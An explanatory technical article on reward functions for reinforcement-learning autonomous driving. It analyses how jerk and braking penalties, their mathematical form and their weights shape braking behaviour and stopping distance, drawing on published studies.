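# Reward functions for autonomous driving: penalties on jerk and braking, and the choice of weights

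## What is a driving reward function made of?

A reward function for autonomous driving is a formula that scores a driving program at every moment of a drive. It adds to the score for progress along the road, subtracts for hard braking, and subtracts much more for hitting anything. Engineers use such formulas in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program tries different actions, usually in a simulator, without being shown how to do things like stop at a red light, and training reinforces whatever raises the total score. The formula therefore determines much of how the finished car drives, including behavior its writer never thought about.

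### One short drive

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that these methods share. The agent, meaning the program that drives, observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a reward for the result, and repeats the process from its new situation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network whose outputs set the steering, throttle and brake. Periodically, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

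A simulated car has nine seconds to drive on an empty street. It accelerates at 2 m/s² for three seconds, reaching 6 m/s (about 22 km/h). It holds that speed for three seconds, then brakes to a halt over the last three, 36 metres from where it started. The simulator divides the drive into 90 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the agent acts and collects a reward at each step. These timings are realistic. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) used steps of 0.1 seconds and episodes, or simulated drives, of 9.1 seconds. The paper's simulator, PufferDrive, ends an episode early if the car hits something, leaves the road or reaches its goal.

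Suppose the reward function gives 1 point per metre and deducts 0.1 points for every time step in which the car gains or loses speed at more than 1.5 m/s². A brisk drive of 90 time steps covers 36 metres and exceeds the limit in 60 of them, so it earns 36 points and loses 6. Its return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, is 30. A gentler policy that changes speed at exactly 1.5 m/s² reaches only 4.5 m/s and covers 27 metres in the same time, with no deductions, for a return of 27. Training would favour the brisk drive. If the deduction is 0.2 points instead, the brisk drive's return falls to 24 and training would favour the gentle one, even though the street, car and learning algorithm are unchanged.

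Most training also discounts the future. A discount factor, written γ and slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every time step of delay, so the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a collision penalty of 100 points in the last of the 90 steps counts for about 41 at the start of the drive. Halve the time step without touching γ, and the same crash, still nine seconds away, counts for about 17. A reader who does not know both numbers cannot tell how far ahead an agent has reason to look. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat a paper that omits either of them as showing a warning sign of careless design.

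### Safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules

Published reward functions have more terms than the toy example above. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted these terms into four categories in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*.

Safety terms mostly penalise collisions. The simplest version deducts a fixed amount for any collision, so a scrape at parking speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at full speed. One refinement multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s is penalised 67 times as heavily as one at 1 m/s. Other terms apply before contact and deduct more as the time to collision falls further below some threshold. The time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if both kept their current speed and direction.

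Progress terms encourage the agent to reach its destination. The most direct form is a single reward on arrival, but it comes so late that the agent can hardly learn which of its hundreds of actions led to it. Designers therefore tend to give a reward at every time step, for speed, distance covered or staying close to a target speed. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that an agent can collect such rewards while driving away from its destination, so they prefer to measure distance along the planned route.

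There is less agreement about the comfort family than about the other three. Some functions penalise strong acceleration and deceleration, fewer penalise jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), and some penalise large steering angles. Nine of the works in the review had no comfort term.

Terms for traffic rules reward keeping to the lane or giving way, and penalise speeding. None of the reviewed functions treated the speed limit as strict. The penalty grows with the excess speed, so driving slightly over the limit incurs only a small penalty.

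Some terms could belong to more than one family. A reward for driving near the centre of the lane encourages behaviour that usually leads to good results, whereas a collision penalty concerns a result itself. Adding rewards of the first kind is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they examined.

To get one number per time step, designers usually add everything up:

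r = w₁S + w₂P + w₃C + w₄L

Here S, P, C and L stand for the safety, progress, comfort and traffic-law terms at that step. S and C are normally zero or negative. Each w is a weight that sets how much its term counts relative to the others. In the nine-second drive, w₂ was 1, and w₃ was first 0.1 and then 0.2. Most of the functions in the review sum the terms without explicit weights. The choice of units still affects the weighting, since a speed term in kilometres per hour counts 3.6 times as much as the same term in metres per second. The other common practice is to tune the weights by hand, with little guidance on what they should be.

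### Acceleration, jerk and what passengers put up with

Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, in metres per second squared. Deceleration is the rate at which a car loses speed, given as a positive number. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. Under steady braking, a passenger presses against the seat belt with a constant force, and jerk describes how quickly that force builds or fades.

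The table converts some typical rates into the time and distance a car needs between standstill and 50 km/h, excluding reaction time.

| Manoeuvre | Rate (m/s²) | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling away briskly | 2 | 7 | 48 |
| Very gentle stop | 1 | 14 | 96 |
| Normal stop | 1.5 | 9 | 64 |
| Firm stop | 3.5 | 4 | 28 |
| Emergency stop, average driver | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Emergency stop, hypothetical automated car | 7 | 2 | 14 |

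The two emergency figures come from the book *Autonomes Fahren* and assume a dry road; the driver's figure also assumes good tyres. The gentle and normal stops match those in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) tried these stops on 36 passengers on a test track, who rated all of them as comfortable. To design two of the three braking patterns, they recorded a professional chauffeur, who came off the accelerator with a jerk of 0.9 to 1.5 m/s³, let the car coast for about two seconds, and then applied the brake with a softer jerk of 0.3 to 0.6 m/s³. People begin to notice jerk at around 0.53 m/s³, according to earlier work cited in the paper. An emergency stop that reaches a deceleration of 7 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of 14 m/s³.

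Simulated cars produce much larger values. In the nine-second drive, the acceleration jumps from 0 to 2 m/s² within one time step, a jerk of 20 m/s³. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) combines an acceleration part and a jerk part in its reward function for traffic lights, with limits of 2 m/s² for speeding up and 4 m/s² for braking. A car that switched from one limit to the other within a step of 0.1 seconds would have a jerk of 60 m/s³. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that PufferDrive's default controls allow a car to go from full braking to full throttle in a single step.

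Figures from human driving are hard to compare with these. In one large study of everyday driving, the 99th percentile of jerk was 2.6 m/s³, but the researchers had first smoothed the acceleration over one second, which removes the short spikes that a simulator records. A designer who used 2.6 m/s³ as the limit in a simulator with steps of 0.1 seconds would allow the acceleration to change by only 0.26 m/s² per step.

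That figure appears in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023), which measured the limits of comfort directly. The researchers seated 23 people in the front half of a Toyota on a moving platform, had them close their eyes, and gave each 136 short pushes of varying strength and sharpness. Participants scored every push and afterwards matched their scores to words. Forward pushes of up to 0.28 m/s² felt "Excellent", the limit of the acceptable was about 1.23 m/s², and anything above 2.12 m/s² felt "Terrible". The limits were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pushes, the direction of braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones.

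Jerk had a much less consistent effect than acceleration. Stronger acceleration felt worse to 22 of the 23 participants, but higher jerk felt worse to only six and better to twelve, with no clear effect for the other five. The likely reason is that the pushes with higher jerk were also shorter. Some participants said a brief push was over before it could bother them, while others disliked the jolt. De Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that high jerk adds to discomfort, and they did not test the extreme peaks of abrupt braking. Horn and colleagues cite experiments in which jerk mattered more than acceleration. Still, on present evidence, a comfort term built on acceleration has firmer support than one built on jerk.

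The limits also depend on the situation. *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) reports a test in which a real automated car drove 41 passengers around a track and braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. On the simulator scale, even 2.5 m/s² would count as terrible. A plausible explanation is that passengers on the track could see why the car was braking, whereas people on the simulator platform had their eyes shut and complained that they could not tell what was coming. A comfort term that contains only acceleration and jerk penalizes the same braking equally, whether or not passengers can see the reason for it.

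Two passengers in the same car can also judge the same driving differently. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* records 88 such cases under ordinary acceleration and 82 under ordinary braking, so a single threshold in a reward function is at best a typical value.

### The same object with a minus sign

Many self-driving systems choose their path without reinforcement learning. A conventional motion planner generates possible paths for the next few seconds, computes a cost for each and picks the path with the lowest. The cost might be travel time plus a weighted measure of discomfort plus a penalty for passing close to obstacles. Reversing the sign of the cost gives a reward function, so over the same stretch of road and with the same discounting, the path with the lowest total cost has the highest return. A planner does this optimisation during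 the drive, while reinforcement learning does it beforehand and stores the result in the policy.

Knox and colleagues say that designing a reward function is equivalent to designing a cost function, and they offer their tests for faulty rewards to people who write cost functions. Abouelazm and colleagues also extend their criticisms to conventional planners. Engineers who build these planners without machine learning still have to decide how many seconds of delay a smoother stop is worth.

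### Where these rewards are in use

Nearly all training takes place in simulation, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to be free to crash. Much recent work relies on self-play, in which every car in the simulated traffic runs a copy of the same policy and the copies learn from one another's driving. In 2025, researchers at Apple showed with a system named GIGAFLOW that self-play can produce capable policies without any recordings of human drivers. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have since released an open version, described in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, that simulates 10.5 million steps of driving per second on eight graphics processors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weighted sum as the reward, with weights that vary at random from car to car. The policy trained on this reward takes only a simplified map of the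 traffic as input, and is then used as the teacher for a second policy that drives from images.

Reward functions are now also used to train end-to-end models, single networks that take in camera images and output a planned path. These models first learn to imitate recorded human driving. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why imitation is not enough. Small errors accumulate until the car is in a situation that no recording covers. The imitation score also cannot distinguish a smooth path from one full of needless braking if both are equally close to the human path. Developers therefore fine-tune the trained model with reinforcement learning, often using a benchmark's score as the reward.

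An early example, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), rewards sound reasoning, actions that match the reasoning, and safety. A current one is Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run on a car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved the model's driving by 48.9% over the best version without it.

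A higher score does not always mean a smoother ride, even when the score includes comfort. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a comparison of end-to-end models, includes several that developers had fine-tuned using the NAVSIM benchmark score as the reward. The score takes a weighted average of terms including progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2), then multiplies it by factors for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area. Fine-tuning raised the scores of three versions of ReCogDrive by 4 to 5 points out of 100. The reward leaves out a separate comfort measure, which checks whether each new plan is consistent with the one before. In the same family of models, that measure fell from above 85 to 27.5 in one case and 21.5 in another. NoRD, another model in the comparison, lost less than 2 points on it.

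## What does a penalty on jerk make a car do?

A penalty on jerk makes a car change its acceleration gradually. If the policy can tell well ahead that it will have to brake, it brakes sooner and more gently. If something appears without warning, the brakes take longer to reach full force and the car needs more distance to stop. Both effects follow from simple arithmetic, and *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (Hart, Okhrin and Treiber, 2021) provides the necessary numbers. Its model is an early one that controls only speed, so it is easy to analyze.

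### A reward with three terms

The simulated car follows another car, the leader, along a single lane. Every 0.1 seconds it picks an acceleration between −9 m/s², roughly the hardest braking a dry road allows, and 2 m/s². Two small neural networks each propose a value, one for open road and one for following, and the car applies the lower of the two. The network for following learns from this reward:

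r = r_safe + 0.5 × r_gap + 0.004 × r_jerk

The safety term depends on how hard the car would have to brake to avoid hitting the leader, if the leader kept its present speed. Hart and colleagues calculate that deceleration as

b = (closing speed)² / gap

The safety term is zero as long as b is no more than 2 m/s², which they count as comfortable. Above that it is −tanh((b − 2)/9). Because tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out below 1, the term never deducts more than 1 point per time step. Standard mechanics divides by twice the gap, so the printed formula for b gives double the minimum deceleration needed to prevent a crash. A car approaching a stationary one at 15 m/s therefore incurs the penalty from 112 metres away, rather than from 56 metres with the standard formula. The reward has no separate collision penalty.

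The gap term gives up to 1 point for keeping the right distance, which is 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, that is 24.5 metres. The reward drops quickly if the car gets closer and slowly if it falls further back. Hart and colleagues chose the slow decline because a steeper one would reward the car for rushing up to the leader and then braking.

The jerk term is −(j/2)², where j is the jerk and 2 m/s³ is the level treated as comfortable. Because of the square, doubling the jerk quadruples the penalty, and releasing the brake is penalized as much as applying it at the same rate. At 2 m/s³ the weighted penalty is only 0.004 points per step, compared with a reward of up to 0.5 for keeping a good gap. The penalty can grow much larger, though, because a simulator can produce 45 times the comfortable jerk.

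During training, a random process varied the leader's speed around 7.5 m/s, with occasional standstills and stretches above the follower's desired speed of 15 m/s. Each episode lasted 50 seconds and began with a gap of 120 metres. The car-following policy reached its best average reward after about 8,900 episodes. Hart and colleagues found the weights by experiment and describe the training as quite unstable.

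### What it costs to brake all at once

Suppose the car goes from no braking to 9 m/s² in a single time step. The jerk is 9 / 0.1 = 90 m/s³, and the weighted penalty is

0.004 × (90/2)² = 8.1

If the car spreads the same change evenly over n steps, the jerk in each step is 90/n and the penalty in each step is 8.1/n², so the total penalty is 8.1/n.

| Time taken to reach 9 m/s² (s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Total penalty |
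|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 0.18 |

The jerk penalty for braking fully in one step is thus as large as eight steps of the worst possible safety penalty. Building up to full braking over half a second reduces the jerk penalty by 6.48 points, which is more than the safety term could deduct in six steps. So a policy can earn a higher total reward by braking gradually even when the danger is greatest. If the car brakes at 9 m/s² until it stops, its acceleration then jumps back to zero, which adds another 8.1 to the penalty, so a squared jerk term also favours releasing the brakes gradually.

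When the danger is foreseeable, the same calculation favours braking early. A car that sees a standing vehicle far ahead can build up to a comfortable 2 m/s² of braking over one second, for a total penalty of 0.04 points. If it waits and then brakes fully in one step, the penalty is 8.1. Discounting narrows the difference, because with the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a penalty five seconds away counts for only about 8% of its full amount. That reduces the late stop's penalty to 0.62, which is still about fifteen times that of the early one. A policy that learns this will start braking while the gap is long, even though the reward has no term for anticipation.

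### The price in metres

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant deceleration b stops in v²/(2b). From 15 m/s (54 km/h) at 9 m/s², that gives

15² / (2 × 9) = 12.5 m

Now let the braking build up evenly over half a second, a jerk of 18 m/s³. The average deceleration during the build-up is 4.5 m/s², so the car loses 2.25 m/s and is still doing 12.75 m/s when the brakes reach full force. Without any braking it would have covered 7.5 metres in that time. The growing deceleration takes off 18 × 0.5³ / 6, or about 0.4 metres, which leaves 7.1. The rest of the stop takes 12.75² / 18, or 9.0 metres. In total:

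7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 16.2 m

The gradual stop needs 3.7 metres more, almost a car length. If the obstacle is 12.5 metres away, the car that brakes at once stops just short of it, and the other car hits it at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. (In the simulator, where deceleration rises in five equal jumps and the first takes effect immediately, the gradual stop takes about 15.4 metres.)

A jerk penalty can be harmful when a car has to brake suddenly. The penalty encourages the car to start braking early, and if it starts 50 metres early, taking half a second to build up braking force does no damage. But when a child runs out from between parked cars, the car can't start early. The policy must then choose between a large jerk penalty and a longer stop, and a high enough jerk weight will make it favour the longer stop.

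One way around the problem is to override the policy in emergencies. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* describes a car that compares its gap with a minimum safe distance at every step. If the gap is too short, the car brakes at its maximum of 4 m/s², whatever the policy outputs. The jerk penalty still affects ordinary driving, but it cannot delay emergency braking.

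### How the trained car drove

Hart and colleagues first placed a stationary car 200 metres ahead of the follower. The follower accelerated to 15 m/s, then braked early and gently, as the arithmetic suggests it should. It began to brake when the gap fell below 70 metres, never decelerated at more than about 2 m/s², and stopped about 2 metres behind the other car.

Then the leader drove off, settled at a speed somewhat below 15 m/s and braked to a halt at 9 m/s². The follower braked at up to about 5 m/s² and did not hit the leader. Its jerk stayed within a slightly stricter comfort limit of 1.5 m/s³ except at the beginning.

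The test is milder than it sounds, because the leader also needs room to stop. At 15 m/s, the follower would have had 37 metres to stop in, made up of its 24.5-metre gap and the leader's 12.5-metre braking distance. That takes a constant deceleration of about 3 m/s², and less at lower speeds. At its peak, the follower braked harder than this, as one would expect if it built up its braking gradually and had to make up for it later. But it never needed full braking, so the test does not show what the policy would do when full braking is needed, which is when a jerk penalty is dangerous.

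The policy also drove smoothly in groups of cars. When five cars running the trained policy followed a leader in a line, the leader's abrupt changes of speed faded towards the back, and the last car's acceleration varied least. The same happened when the leader replayed the recorded motion of a real car in Naples. The Naples experimenters had also recorded three real drivers following that car, and the first three simulated followers accelerated and braked less than those drivers did.

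Hart and colleagues also trained three versions with the same weights but different desired time gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The version with the shortest gap followed more closely and accelerated and braked harder. A car close behind its leader has less time to react, so it cannot smooth its speed changes as much. The same jerk weight can therefore produce quite different rides, depending on the desired time gap in another term of the reward.

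For comparison they used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for simulated traffic that involves no learning:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap, and s* the desired gap, which grows with speed and closing speed. Hart and colleagues fitted this formula to the first driver in Naples and trained a new policy with the same desired speed, time gap and accelerations in its reward. The policy matched the real driver's gaps somewhat better than the formula did, with an error score of 389 against 418. It also received about 2% more reward, 6,860 points against 6,730.

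That second margin is small, given that the policy was trained on exactly this reward and the Intelligent Driver Model has no jerk penalty. In another test, behind 15 recorded lead vehicles, the shortest time to collision was 1.99 seconds for the policy and 2.04 seconds for the Intelligent Driver Model. Although its minimum was slightly lower, the policy mostly kept longer times to collision.

None of these tests included a policy trained without the jerk term, so we cannot tell from them how much of the smoothness it caused. The safety term also favours early braking, since it deducts points as soon as the required deceleration exceeds 2 m/s², and the slow decline of the gap term helps too. Judging by the arithmetic, the jerk term probably contributed, especially to the gradual start and end of braking.

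The situations a policy encounters in training also matter. In a follow-up, *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2024) report that conventional reward designs can encourage aggressive approaches to other vehicles. They also report that existing methods that train on recorded driving fail in safety-critical situations, because events such as emergency braking are rare in the recordings. A jerk penalty probably makes this worse, because a policy that almost never needs to brake hard in training learns that gradual braking reduces the penalty but seldom learns when it is too slow.

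### Squares, roots and thresholds

Other researchers penalise jerk with different formulas, and the choice of formula can reverse the penalty's effect. One way to check a formula is to compare the total penalty for a change in braking made in one time step with the total for the same change spread over five.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) squares the jerk without first dividing it by a comfortable value. Spreading the change still cuts the penalty to a fifth, but the size of the penalty depends entirely on the units and the time step, which is one second here. The car can change its speed by up to 3 m/s per step, so switching from full acceleration to full braking gives a jerk of 6 m/s³ and a penalty of 36 points. The penalty is 10 for running a red light and 50 for a collision. That ratio is probably not deliberate,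 since a car accelerating hard when the light turns red would be penalized less for running it than for braking fully.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) divides the jerk by the largest value possible in the simulator and does not square it. If the formula uses the magnitude of the jerk, one large change in acceleration receives the same penalty as five small ones that add up to it. Such a term discourages pumping the brake, because every reversal adds to the penalty, but gives the car no reason to brake gradually.

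A third group of formulas penalizes jerk only above a threshold. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) does not penalize jerk below 2 m/s³, so a car can rock gently back and forth indefinitely without penalty. Above that threshold, the penalty is 0.05 points per m/s³. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) applies a flat deduction whenever jerk exceeds 5 m/s³ or acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². If we consider only the jerk limit, a car that brakes to 9 m/s² in one step of 0.1 seconds receives one deduction. Spreading the change over five steps still produces a jerk of 18 m/s³ at each step, so the car receives five deductions. It avoids them only by taking at least 1.8 seconds to reach 9 m/s², so a car that must do so sooner minimizes its jerk penalty by braking all at once.

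Thresholds also differ widely. *CaRL* (2025) sets the limit for jerk along the direction of travel at 30 m/s³ in the CARLA simulator and 4.13 m/s³ in the nuPlan simulator.

*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* uses a penalty based on the fourth root of jerk as a share of its maximum. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated* (2026) uses the same reward function in simulations of whole traffic streams. A fourth root rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Some designers also use this shape for braking. Switching from full acceleration to full braking in one step of 0.04 seconds counts as the maximum jerk and adds a penalty of 1 point before weighting. Spreading the same change over five steps raises the total penalty to 3.3 points, and spreading it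 over a full second raises it to 11.

The car loses fewer points by making each change in acceleration all at once and then holding its acceleration constant, which is the opposite of what the squared form encourages. Small corrections are heavily penalised, since even 1% of the maximum jerk loses the car 0.32 points. The trained cars may still have had less jerk than the human drivers in the comparison because they could avoid this penalty by leaving the pedals alone. The reward also penalises strong acceleration, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the jerk term.

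| Form of the jerk penalty | Total when the same change takes five steps instead of one |
|---|---|
| Squared | One fifth |
| Proportional to the size of the jerk | The same |
| Proportional, but only above a threshold | The same, or zero if every step stays below the threshold |
| Flat deduction above a threshold | Five times as much, or zero if every step stays below the threshold |
| Fourth root | 3.3 times as much |

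Jerk is negative when the driver applies the brake and positive when the driver releases it. Squaring removes the sign, and the fourth-root formula uses the absolute value, but the formulas printed by Hu and colleagues and by Abouelazm and colleagues keep the sign. With a weight of −0.05 and a jerk of −20 m/s³, the comfort term of Hu and colleagues would give the car 1 point for stamping on the brake, compared with 1.5 points for driving at the speed limit.

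In the 2025 formula of Abouelazm and colleagues, the signed jerk terms would cancel out over a drive that starts and ends at a steady speed. Each term is proportional to the change in acceleration over one step, and over such a drive those changes add up to zero. Apart from the effect of discounting, the car would receive no total penalty for jerk, however roughly it drove. Both papers describe the term as a penalty, so their programs probably use absolute values, and anyone who copied the printed formula into a simulator would get a different reward.

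De Winkel and colleagues found that many people prefer a short, sharp push to a longer one, and none of these forms reflects that preference. The squared form is the only one in the table that always penalizes a gradual change less than an abrupt one, and it also discourages an emergency stop most strongly.

### Training with and without the penalty

The most direct test would be to train the same car twice, with and without a jerk term, and change nothing else. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a drone, in which the researchers removed individual reward terms before training. Without the jerk penalty, the drone made small, rapid oscillations, and its average jerk in simulation went up. Training does not discourage a policy from twitching the controls unless the reward penalizes it. The same is true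 for cars, but a drone has no passengers and no car behind it, so the result is weak evidence of how much a jerk term matters on a road.

The comparisons with cars change several things at once. Braoui and colleagues trained a "comfort" policy with their squared jerk term and a "fast" policy without it. The comfort policy had smoother speed curves and was only slightly slower, averaging 4.40 m/s against 4.51. It also stayed 6.4 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 3.0 seconds for the fast policy. Neither policy crashed in its 25 test drives. But the comfort policy's rewards for speed and for keeping a normal distance were also half as large, and either change could have made it stay farther behind. Braoui and colleagues report average jerk only for the comfort policy, at 0.2 m/s³.

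Abouelazm and colleagues added their comfort terms at the same time as rewards for staying near the lane centre and near a target speed. In light traffic, the share of drives that ended off the road fell from 23.2% to 0.2%, and the share that ended in a collision fell from 42.5% to 35.5%. In dense traffic, the collision rate hardly changed, going from 61.9% to 62.7%. The lane-centre reward probably explains the drop in off-road drives, and the jerk term may have had no effect on either off-road drives or collisions.

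*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports a score of 72.0 for a planner trained only on safety rewards and 85.3 when progress and comfort rewards were added. Adding comfort to safety and progress raised the score further, but the score includes comfort, so part of that gain is the planner getting better at what the test measures.

The best evidence on what a car loses by driving smoothly comes from a study that used no jerk penalty. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained policies with rewards based on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, but not on comfort. Without limits on their movements, these policies exceeded the limits of even an aggressive human driver on more than a quarter of their steps, mostly through sideways jerk. The researchers then had the simulator allow only actions that kept acceleration and jerk, both forwards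 and sideways, within fixed limits at every step.

| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Reached the goal (%) | Collided (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Aggressive human driver | 96.89 | 1.65 | 0.71 |
| Normal human driver | 92.73 | 2.27 | 1.15 |

Under the aggressive profile, the limits only slightly reduced the share of cars that reached their goals, which supports Rothenhäusler and colleagues' conclusion that the limits do little harm to performance. But collisions more than tripled under that profile and nearly quintupled under the normal one. Two other ways of enforcing the limits gave similar figures. The stopping-distance calculation predicts this pattern, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of limiting jerk because it also limited steering and acceleration.

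The researchers reasonably reply that the low collision rate without limits was never a fair baseline, because it depended on last-moment swerves and stops that no passenger would accept. They also point out that a designer can choose a looser profile. But drivers rarely make emergency stops, so a profile based on ordinary driving may be too strict to allow them.

Even with the limits, the policy often accelerated and braked hard. Under the aggressive profile, its forward acceleration or braking was between the normal and aggressive limits in about 74% of steps. The reward had no comfort term, so it did not discourage this.

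A penalty on jerk gives the policy a reason to drive gently all the time, but the policy can still brake violently and will do so whenever the expected gain in reward exceeds the penalty. With the weights of Hart and colleagues, full braking in one step loses 8.1 points. A collision penalty of 50, the figure in the traffic-light reward, would still count for about 30 if the crash were one second away, which would easily justify the stop. A safety term that deducts at most 1 point per step might not be enough to justify it.

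## What does a penalty on braking make a car do, and does softening it help?

A penalty on braking encourages a car to slow down early and gently, as the designer intends. But the car can also avoid the penalty by driving slowly everywhere, by swerving, or by not braking when it should. Braking is uncomfortable, but it is the main way to avoid a crash. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues found two reward functions that specifically penalise hard braking, and they warn that such penalties may conflict with the safety objective.

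Safety, as well as comfort, is a reason to discourage braking, because a car that brakes for no visible reason is easy to run into. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and minor incidents while driving themselves, not counting a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In 25 of the 37, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The report does not give the number of rear-end collisions that followed hard braking.

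Unlike a jerk penalty, a penalty on deceleration applies at every time step while the car is braking, so its total depends on how long the car brakes as well as how hard.

### Penalising the brake or the danger

A reward function can deduct points when the car brakes hard, or when the car gets into a situation where it will soon have to. Suppose a car doing 15 m/s is 30 metres from a stationary one. It can still stop, but only by braking at 3.75 m/s² all the way. If the reward function penalises braking above 3 m/s², the car loses points for the braking it needs to avoid a crash. If it penalises the situation, the car loses points until it slows down, so braking raises the return. The safety term of Hart and colleagues is of the second type, because it depends on the deceleration the car needs rather than the deceleration it applies.

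Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous risk term, such as one based on time to collision. They prefer this measure over distance because a short distance is often harmless, as in a slow queue, whereas a short time to collision requires an immediate response.

Time to collision has a drawback of its own, though. Suppose a car brakes at a steady 2 m/s² from 15 m/s and stops 2 metres behind a stationary car. When its speed is v, the remaining gap is 2 + v²/4 metres, so the time to collision is

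2/v + v/4 seconds

The time to collision is 3.9 seconds when the braking starts and falls to 1.4 seconds when the car has slowed to 2.8 m/s. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* penalises every time to collision below 4 seconds, so a car would lose points during almost all of this gentle stop. The deceleration the car needs never exceeds 2 m/s², so a term based on needed deceleration is a better way to distinguish an ordinary stop from an emergency.

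Even so, the study's weights favour braking when there is danger. The car loses about 1.1 points per time step when the time to collision is 2 seconds, but only 0.3 for braking at the maximum of 4 m/s².

The same reward function also penalises braking when the light turns amber and the car is too close to stop comfortably, since braking then could be a mistake. At 15 m/s, the stopping distance is 79 metres, based on a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s². A car that brakes at amber from closer than that loses up to 1 point per time step, as long as any car ahead has already crossed the line.

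Driving on makes sense from 30 metres, because the car can cross during the three seconds of amber. From 60 metres, the car would take four seconds to reach the line and would run the red light, although braking at 1.9 m/s² would stop it in time. The trained cars ran no red lights in 128 simulated approaches. Either other parts of the system outweighed the braking penalty, or the tests rarely put a car at the critical distance.

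### An early braking agent

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward for a single task, which was braking for a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. Every 0.1 seconds the simulated car either keeps its speed or brakes at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². With the constants they chose, the reward is

r = −(0.001 × d² + 0.1) × (speed lost in this step) − (0.01 × v² + 100, if the car hits the pedestrian)

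where d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. Coming within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian counts as a hit.

The first term discourages early braking. The penalty for losing 1 m/s of speed is 5.7 points at a distance of 75 metres, 0.5 at 20 metres and 0.1 at 5 metres. This favours hard braking, because a car that brakes hard can start later, when the penalty is smaller. The term does not measure comfort. The table shows the approximate total for a car that starts at 15 m/s and stops 5 metres from the pedestrian, without discounting.

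| Braking (m/s²) | Distance at which braking starts (m) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 44 | 8.3 |
| 5.9 | 24 | 3.9 |
| 9.8 | 16 | 2.8 |

The second term is the collision penalty. Chae and colleagues made it grow with speed because otherwise a car that could no longer avoid the pedestrian would gain nothing by slowing down. With their constants, however, the effect is small: the penalty is 102.25 points for a crash at 15 m/s and 100.25 for one at 5 m/s. If the car is certain to hit someone at 15 m/s, slowing by 1 m/s reduces the collision penalty by about 0.3 points, which exceeds the braking penalty only within about 14 metres of the pedestrian. Once the car has slowed to about 5 m/s, further braking no longer reduces the total penalty at any distance. Whether the car behaves sensibly in an unavoidable crash therefore depends on two seemingly minor constants, 0.01 and 0.1.

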